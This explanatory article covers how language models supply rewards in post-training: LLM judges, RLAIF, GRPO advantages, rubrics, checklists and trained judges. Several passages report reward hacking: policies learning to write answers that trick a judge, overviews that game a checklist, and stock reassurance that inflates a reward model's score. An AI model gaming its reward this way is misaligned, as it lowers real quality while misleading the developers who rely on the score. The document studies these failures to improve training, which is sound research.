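# Language models as the source of reward: LLM judges, self-rewarding training and reference-probability rewards

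## Why language models are used to score other models' answers

A language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to give more useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer, a person, or a second language model that reads the answer and returns a score or verdict. A language model in this last role is called a judge (also "LLM-as-a-judge" or "generative reward model").

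### Policies, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training: the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is usually one number for the whole answer. It carries no advice on how to improve, so training works by trial. The policy samples an answer, and the algorithm moves the parameters according to

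$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more probable. The factor $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than average. A positive $A$ makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the policy-gradient algorithms in use differ mainly in how they estimate $A$ and how they keep each step small. All of them take the reward as given, so if a worse answer gets the higher reward, it becomes more likely.

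The policy starts out as a capable model, and an unrestrained search for reward can ruin it. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It grows when the policy favours text that the frozen copy finds improbable, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

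For most requests, nobody can write down $r$ as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns it from comparisons. People choose between two answers to a prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one answer scores a point higher than the other, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method others adopted, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the subsequent reinforcement learning.

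Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the reward model. The trick is algebraic. The policy that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only differences between two rewards matter for a comparison, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

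$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The only label DPO needs is which answer was preferred, so it works well with a judge that picks the better answer.

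### GRPO, with one group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes numerical rewards. Older algorithms trained a second large network to estimate the average reward that an answer should beat. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses the group's own average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

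It also clips the update, so that no single step moves an answer's probability far, and adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers per question and weighted the KL penalty by $\beta = 0.04$.

Suppose a model gives four answers to the question "You throw a ball straight up. What is its acceleration at the highest point?" The right answer is 9.8 m/s² downwards, and the common wrong answer is zero. If one answer is right and three say zero, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. For this reason, Lambert reports,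 many developers keep only questions that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Scores from a judge go through the same formula. If a judge marks four essays 7, 7, 8 and 6, the advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. If it marks them 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 6.9, the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so small inconsistencies in the judge's marking can affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

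### Where rule checkers stop

The simplest reward comes from a rule checker, a program that applies fixed rules. If a policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it puts its final answer in a marked box, and the checker compares that answer with 77. For code, the checker runs the program on unit tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. These rewards are hard enough to cheat that, according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty.

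An explanation of opportunity cost has no boxed final answer to compare with a reference, and no fixed rule determines whether it is clear or complete. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that such measures often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. A letter of advice is even harder to score this way, because two good letters may have almost no sentences in common.

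Free-form science answers can be right or wrong, but a right answer can be worded in many ways. If a question asks for a ball's acceleration at some point in its flight, "g, towards the ground" and "the same as at every other moment of the flight" are both correct. A program that searches for "9.8" rejects both and accepts "9.8 m/s² upwards", which is wrong. A reader who knows some physics would grade all three correctly.

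People can do this reading, but they cost much more than models. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Exchanging noise for bias is not obviously good for training, because noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, while a bias pushes in the same direction every time.

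### From human to AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model for part of the judging. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harmfulness. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trained a new model on the rewrites. The new model wrote two answers to a provocative prompt. The researchers gave both answers to a second model, the feedback model, along with one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and asked it which answer was less harmful, (A) or (B). They used the probabilities it gave to the two options as the label.

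Anthropic used the feedback model's 182,831 comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, to train a reward model (which it calls a "preference model"), and then trained the policy against that reward model. People therefore still decided what counted as helpful. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found those trained with AI comparisons less harmful than those trained on human labels alone. Bai and colleagues also note that this differs less from ordinary RLHF than it may seem, since the reward in RLHF already comes from a model. The difference is in the source of that model's training labels.

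Training a model on a language model's preferences instead of people's is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the model's probabilities match people's, and on how the differences affect a policy trained on them.

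*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared policies trained on AI feedback with policies trained on human feedback. In summarization, human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time when each was compared with a baseline trained on neither. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither gap was statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy.

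In the same paper, Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. A reward model learns from answers the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new answers resemble those less as it changes. In "direct" RLAIF, a judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rescaled rating is the reward. This requires a call to the judge for every sampled answer, so they used a small one. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small judge's preferences. When picking the better of two summaries, the small judge agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest model tested. A mediocre judge was evidently good enough to improve this policy on this task, though it is unclear how long that would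 last under harder training.

### Two questions that sort the methods

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides rewards into rule-based, model-based and self-reward. Rewards that come from language models can mostly be sorted by whether the question comes with a reference answer, meaning one known or assumed to be correct, and by whether the scorer is another model or the policy itself. The ball question has a reference answer, but a letter of advice to a friend who wants to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse does not.

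| | Another model scores | The policy scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference answer** (the ball) | A judge reads the policy's answer beside "9.8 m/s² downwards" and decides whether they agree | The policy reasons about the ball; the reward comes from the probability it then gives to "9.8 m/s² downwards" |
| **No reference answer** (the letter) | A judge rates each letter or picks the better of two, and its verdicts serve as reward or train a reward model, as in Constitutional AI and RLAIF | The policy writes several letters, grades them, and trains on its own grades |

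The upper right cell holds reference-probability rewards, which need no written verdict. The lower right holds self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024. Li and colleagues observe that evaluation in the upper row is limited by the quality and variety of the references. Methods in the lower row use no reference, and their evaluation suffers wherever the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

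Some methods don't fit neatly into one cell of the table. In the dialogue experiment of Lee and colleagues, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from. They call this strict self-improvement, and raters preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. But the judge stayed frozen while the policy changed, so the two were different models after the first update, and the case belongs in the left column. A reference-probability reward also moves to the left column if a separate model computes the probability. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, can fall between the rows. For example, Lambert reproduces instructions that have a model turn a reference answer into 7 to 20 weighted criteria, which the judge can then use to mark answers.

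### Errors, and what a policy does with them

A false positive is a wrong or bad answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a right or good one that it rejects. The four answers about the ball show how their effects on training differ. Suppose the judge accepts one of the "zero" answers because the argument reads well. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. The accepted wrong answer, which should have had an advantage of −0.58, is now reinforced as strongly as the right one. If the judge instead rejects the single right answer, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A false negative does more harm when the group has two right answers and the judge rejects one of them, because the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and the policy learns to avoid it.

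Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors while true quality stalls or falls. It requires no intent. If a judge overrates a certain feature, answers with that feature get positive advantages, the policy produces more of them, and the next round of training starts from that changed policy. In an early case, Bai and colleagues trained too long against their reward model, and the policy became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most of those requests.

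A rising reward does not show whether the answers have improved, because it also rises when the policy has found a flaw in the reward. Experimenters therefore need a gold evaluator, a more trusted standard that measures quality but is not used to compute the reward. It may be a rule checker, a stronger judge or a panel of people, like the raters in the Google experiments. "Gold" is a relative term, since human annotators agreed with one another only 73 to 77% of the time in the data behind the summarisation task.

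## How a written judgement becomes a reward

A judge produces text, but GRPO needs a number and DPO needs a preference between two answers. Developers therefore write instructions for the judge, extract a verdict from its reply and convert that verdict into a reward. How they do each step affects what the policy learns, even when the judge stays the same.

### From instructions to a parsed verdict

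*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a judge that scores one answer at a time. The judge receives the user's request and the policy's answer, with lines marking where the answer starts and ends. It must first consider whether the answer does exactly what the user asked, and then weigh helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. It must also treat any answer written to trick it as very poor, a rule the researchers added because policies in early runs had learned to write such answers. The judge must reply with a single integer from 0 to 9. Other projects use scales of 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, and the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues uses an additive five-point scale.

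Some judges give the verdict immediately, while others reason first. The most thorough judge in the Liu experiments wrote an average of 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before its one-digit score. Every sampled answer needs such a judgement, so the team used four GPU machines to train the policy and another four to run the judge.

A short program then looks for the verdict in the reply. To make this easier, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had to reply in JSON, a standard data format, with one field called "rating". But judges sometimes repeat themselves, never stop writing or leave the field out. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges gave malformed replies 5 to 10% of the time after the first stage of training, and less than 1% of the time after further training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge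 trained with a separate format reward, which is zero unless the reply is valid JSON with all the required fields.

Even infrequent failures can distort training, because one failure changes the advantage of every answer in its group. Suppose four letters of advice all deserve an 8, but the program cannot read one of the verdicts and records a zero. GRPO then gives three letters an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid a letter as good as the others. If 5% of verdicts fail independently, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one failure, and at 1% about 8% do. Developers can avoid the false zero by asking the judge again or leaving the answer out of the group.

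The policy's own answer can also be unreadable, and a penalty makes sense in that case because the policy can learn to state its answer clearly. It has no such control over a judge's formatting errors, such as a missing closing bracket. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers reasoning across many subjects, gave a reward of −0.5 when a program could not find a final answer in the policy's text.

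### Scoring one answer at a time

In pointwise judging the simplest reward is the score itself. Whole-number scores produce many ties, however, and a group in which every answer gets a 7 teaches the policy nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore used the expected score,

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $x$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the allowed scores add up to one.

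Suppose a judge scores two letters to the friend who wants to retrain as a nurse. For the first letter, it gives probability 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, so the expected score is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. For the second, it gives 0.3 to a 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.1 to an 8, so the expected score is 6.8. The most likely score is 7 for both letters, so they would tie if the judge reported only that score.

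If the scale has only two values, 0 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", the expected score is the probability of "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models to answer whether a solution was correct and used this probability as the score. One version reasoned before answering, and using its scores to choose the best of many sampled solutions raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

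When a judge reasons before scoring, the probability of each score depends on the reasoning it happened to write. On another run, it might mention a different flaw and give a different score. Developers can reduce this variation by running the judge several times and averaging the scores. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, took the mean of 25 sampled scores between 0 and 100. Grading their training data this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 40 hours with five samples. Five samples worked about as well on two tests of instruction following, but gave less consistent gains on a third, which has harder and more ambiguous requirements.

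Averaging can't separate two answers if the judge gives both the same score every time. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and got a clean translation from one answer and a jumble of several languages from the other. A judge that gave a single overall score averaged 100 for both over 25 samples each. When the researchers had the same model score separate criteria, including whether the translation was accurate and complete, the clean translation averaged 95.2 and the jumble averaged 0.

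### Comparing answers in pairs

It can be easier to say which of two letters is better than to decide whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. Pairwise judging relies on this. To use its verdicts in GRPO, Liu and colleagues converted them into a win rate, the share of the other answers in the group that an answer beats:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,].$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If letter A beats B, C and D, letter B beats C and D, and letter C beats D, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for A to D. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.37, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

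Win rates keep the order of the answers but lose the distances between them. Suppose a pointwise judge would have scored the four letters 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0. Letter C is almost as good as the best one, and its advantage would be +0.54 with these scores. With win rates it is −0.45, so training makes a good letter less likely. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In a group of three, every answer then has a win rate of 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

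The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, whether the letters are all excellent or all terrible. This constant average doesn't harm the update, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway, but it makes the training reward useless for tracking progress. Liu and colleagues had to track it by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

The main practical problem with pairwise judging is the amount of computation it takes. A group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for a group of eight and 2,016 for the groups of 64 in the DeepSeekMath run. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements, but cancels any preference for the answer shown first. With groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as training with a pointwise one, and they ran no larger experiments with the pairwise judge.

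### Checking against a reference answer

When the question comes with a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same thing. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed the judge the question, the reference and the last line of the policy's solution. The judge had to reply "YES" if the answers matched and "NO" if they did not, or if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

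Two rewards based on the judge's verdict were tested. The binary reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The soft reward is the judge's probability of YES if the verdict is YES, and one minus its probability of NO if the verdict is NO. Both formulas for the soft reward give roughly the probability of YES, as long as the judge gives almost no probability to other words. Any other reply earns zero.

Consider four answers to the ball question from the previous section, with "9.8 m/s² downwards" as the reference:

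| Policy's answer | Probability of YES | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "g, towards the ground" | 0.90 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.37 |
| "the same as at every other moment of the flight" | 0.60 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| "9.8 m/s² upwards" | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| "zero" | 0.02 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.20 |

The soft reward gives uncertain verdicts less weight. This helps when the judge is wrong, but it also weakens the signal for the second answer, which is correct though oddly worded.

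Su and colleagues tested this on university exam questions in at least 48 subjects, removing the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to write its own answers. By their count, fixed rules could check only 45.4% of such questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several algorithms. With the simplest algorithm, the policy reached 24.2% accuracy when trained on a rule checker, 27.3% on binary verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 31.2% on that judge's soft rewards. Soft rewards had no such advantage with another algorithm or in mathematics. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions lowered accuracy with the rule checker from 26.2% to 16.9% but raised accuracy with the judge from 30.8% to 35.0%.

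Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the final answers behind these figures, but it had also supplied the verdicts used to train the smaller judge. A policy that learned to exploit errors common to both models would therefore look better than it was. Su and colleagues found that the grader agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they checked only a sample of answers, which doesn't rule out the problem.

Ma and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because their main tests are largely multiple choice. They trained a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters to write out its reasoning and then label an answer true or false. In one example, the question was how much work it takes to push a box. The reference answer was "4.9 J" and the policy wrote "4.9 N·m", which is also correct because a newton-metre of work is a joule. The rule checker rejected the policy's answer, but the judge accepted it.

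In a sample of 50,000 answers that the larger model Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, the small judge agreed 78.7% of the time and the rule checker 22.2%. Because the sample included only answers marked correct, these figures don't measure how often either one accepts wrong answers. After 120 training steps from the same starting model, the policy trained with the judge scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained with the rule checker scored 58.1%. On three other measures, the judge-trained policy led by 0.4 to 1.5 points. It was clearly better, but by much less than the difference in agreement would suggest.

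Ma and colleagues' reward also penalised differences in length from the reference answer. A correct answer earned 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference, up to ten units, so an answer four units too long would earn 0.8. The penalty discourages listing several possible answers so that one might match, but it also lowers the reward for a correct answer with a short explanation.

If the reference is wrong, the policy earns the reward by repeating the mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. Comparing final answers also ignores how the policy reached its answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

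### Adding up a rubric

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. For the letter, one criterion might be that it discusses the loss of income during retraining (weight 5), another that it suggests spending a day with a working nurse (weight 3), and a third that it is warm in tone (weight 2). The judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

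$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

A letter that meets the first two criteria earns (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Dividing by the total weight puts questions with long and short rubrics on the same scale. With a single criterion, "the final answer matches the reference", the formula gives the binary reward of the previous format.

The sum lets strengths make up for failures, even serious ones. Gunjal and colleagues give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 mEq, but the reference recommends a cautious 150. The rubric has seven criteria. In training, essential criteria had weight 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and "pitfalls" (common mistakes to avoid) 0.9, so the seven weights total 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula correctly, uses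 the patient's data and then recommends 780 mEq. It meets one essential and one important criterion, so it earns 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 even though its dose is more than five times the recommended one. If the other answers in the group earn less, GRPO reinforces it.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, analysed when this partial credit helps. They had the judge answer each criterion several times, counted the criterion as met if enough replies were "yes", and used the unweighted share of criteria met as the reward. Averaging over criteria reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$ for $K$ criteria, compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. But it adds bias, because an answer that should fail outright still earns some reward.

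Suppose a judge marks answers against a checklist of three criteria and is right about each criterion 90% of the time. An answer that meets two of the three has an expected reward of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63, although a strict marker would give it zero. The mean squared error is 0.63² plus a variance of 0.03, or about 0.43. A single overall verdict that wrongly accepts such answers with probability $f$ has a mean squared error of $f$, so the checklist comes closer to strict marking only if the single verdict would accept more than 43% of these answers. For an answer that meets none of the criteria, the threshold is 4%. Checklists are therefore much better at identifying answers that meet no criteria than at rejecting those that are almost right. Correlated errors increase the checklist's error further, since a judge impressed by fluent writing may accept several criteria at once.

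Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and combines the criteria itself into one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than their fixed weights, but it brings back the coarse scores of pointwise judging, and nobody can see which criterion lowered an answer's rating.

### What rubrics added in *Rubrics as Rewards*

*Rubrics as Rewards* used language models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. It then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The best rubric method beat a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The relative gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level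 science. Rubrics written for each question did better than four generic criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, applied to every question.

A further experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations. It shows how much of the gain came from the rubric and how much from the reference answer:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
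| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain rating, adding a reference raised the trained policy's score by 7.8 points, using a rubric alone raised it by 8.1, and using a rubric written from a reference raised it by 12.0. Policies scored 32.0% when trained with rubrics written without references and 35.9% when the rubrics were written from references, presumably because a model that doesn't know the answer can't specify what a good answer must contain. The rubric alone beat the rating with a reference by 0.3 points here, although Gunjal and colleagues argue that even their weakest rubric method clearly beats it. Elsewhere they report 37.2% for rubrics that the same model wrote from references,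 so differences of about a point mean little.

The weights seem to matter less than the criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, while using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics helped a weak judge most. They raised the trained policy's score on medical questions from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

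HealthBench favours this method because it also uses rubrics, and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which uses neither rubrics nor that judge. Specific criteria seem to help, but the 31% gain on HealthBench does not mean that medical advice improved by 31%.

### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

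Viswanathan and colleagues built their checklists from 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. They had small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. The same model served as the judge. For items that a program could check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the researchers averaged the judge's score with the program's score of 0 or 100.

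For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist has two items: that the word appears (weight 100) and that the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). If the judge gives the first item 96 and the program gives it 100, the item's score is the average, 98. If the second item scores 90, the answer's overall score is (100 × 98 + 75 × 90)/175 = 94.6. The researchers sampled two answers to each request and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item. They trained on these pairs with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

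They compared this with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same judge giving an overall score without a checklist. RewardBench measures how often a judge or reward model ranks the better of two answers first. The other columns show how well the trained policies did on two tests of instruction following and on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness and corrects for length.

| Source of preferences | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench, reasoning | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
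|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 89.9 | 98.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklist | – | – | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 80.7 | 88.5 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork in every reported category of RewardBench, yet training with its rewards produced the better policy on both tests of instruction following. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative because the two judges use the same model and differ only in the checklist. Training with the plain judge made the policy worse on all three tests shown here.

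One likely reason is that a reward model can rank answers well and still add noise when the answers are equally good. Skywork gave two sound sentences containing the word "dense" scores of 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. DPO would have treated the gap between Skywork's scores as a real preference. But the paper's title is too broad, because training with Skywork produced a clearly better policy on AlpacaEval, and the checklist judge was weak on safety, with 71.4% on RewardBench against Skywork's 93.0%. Checklists did best where users had set specific requirements, which is also what checklists measure.

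A checklist gives no credit for anything it leaves out. In early experiments, some policies learned to satisfy the checklist by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone. The policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench when a model wrote the checklist items from the request alone, compared with 75.3 when the model also saw flawed answers.

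### Combined rewards and their use in companies

Developers often combine a rubric with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training agents to search for information and write long reports. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted average makes up half of the reward. Format and citations contribute 20% each, and the use of search contributes 10%. A report with a rubric score of 0.8 out of 1, perfect format and search scores, and half marks for citations earns 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. A report that meets none of the criteria could still earn 0.5 from format, citations and search.

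Rubrics can also supplement rule checkers, which cannot assess whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that uses rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions. It also cites an experiment in which combining rule checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

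Much of this research comes from companies. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, and the studies by Liu, Su and Viswanathan and their colleagues involved researchers at Meta, Tencent and Apple. Their experiments trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which shows that these companies are interested in the methods but not that any commercial product depends on them. There is less evidence from named models and safety training. Su and colleagues cite the 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example of a reference-based judge for mathematics, which needed about 800,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Guan and colleagues that used reasoning models as judges in safety training.

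## Training a model to judge

A judge may be an ordinary chat model prompted to judge answers, such as GPT-4o-mini in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Developers can also train a model to judge, using pairs of answers for which they already know the better one. Both kinds of judge write their verdicts as text, whereas a classical reward model returns only a number.

### How a judge differs from a classical reward model

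The classical reward model of RLHF is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. It takes little compute to run because it processes the answer once and generates no text. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that it gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeated runs can't improve the score. They also describe hybrids, which generate a critique before an added layer produces the score.

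*Generative Verifiers* gives an example of how writing out its reasoning can help a judge catch an error. A man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, and to Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off those two. The solution being judged overlooked the word "each", counted $8 for the pair instead of $16, and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. A classical reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a trained judge that first checked each step in writing scored it 0.0015.

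Prompting alone often produces a poor judge. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (*Generative Reward Models*, 2024) tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on pairs with known labels. It agreed with 52% (barely better than guessing) of the labels when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. Classical reward models built from the same model reached 73 to 74%.

### Learning from right and wrong judgements

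Preference data usually records which answer is better but not why, so developers have to get the reasoning from a model. In filtered fine-tuning, a model writes judgements of labelled pairs, and developers keep the judgements whose verdicts match the labels and train the judge to reproduce them. The filter is weak, because a model that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, so half of its worthless reasoning is kept. *Generative Verifiers* describes a remedy in which the model that wrote the training judgements was also given a correct solution, which made mistakes easier to find, though the judge was not given one.

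On its own, filtered fine-tuning did little in two of the studies that tested it. The accuracy of Mahan and colleagues' judge stayed at about 67%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories trained this way improved only from 60.0% to 60.7%. The model was trained only on judgements it could already write, and it learned nothing from those the filter removed.

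Preference training also uses judgements that reached the wrong verdict. For each pair of answers, developers match one of these with a judgement that reached the right verdict, then apply DPO, with the judgements replacing the answers in the loss. This raised the accuracy of Mahan and colleagues' judge to 73.9%, level with the classical reward models.

### Rewarding the judge for a correct verdict

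In reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy being trained. It reasons about two answers, names the better one, and receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. A rule checker can compute this reward even for a subject such as creative writing, because it only has to compare the letter the judge chose with the letter in the label.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 labelled pairs of answers without human annotators. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which became the worse answer to the original. If the request was for a letter to a friend who wants to retrain as a nurse, the worse letter might advise a friend who wants to become a teacher.

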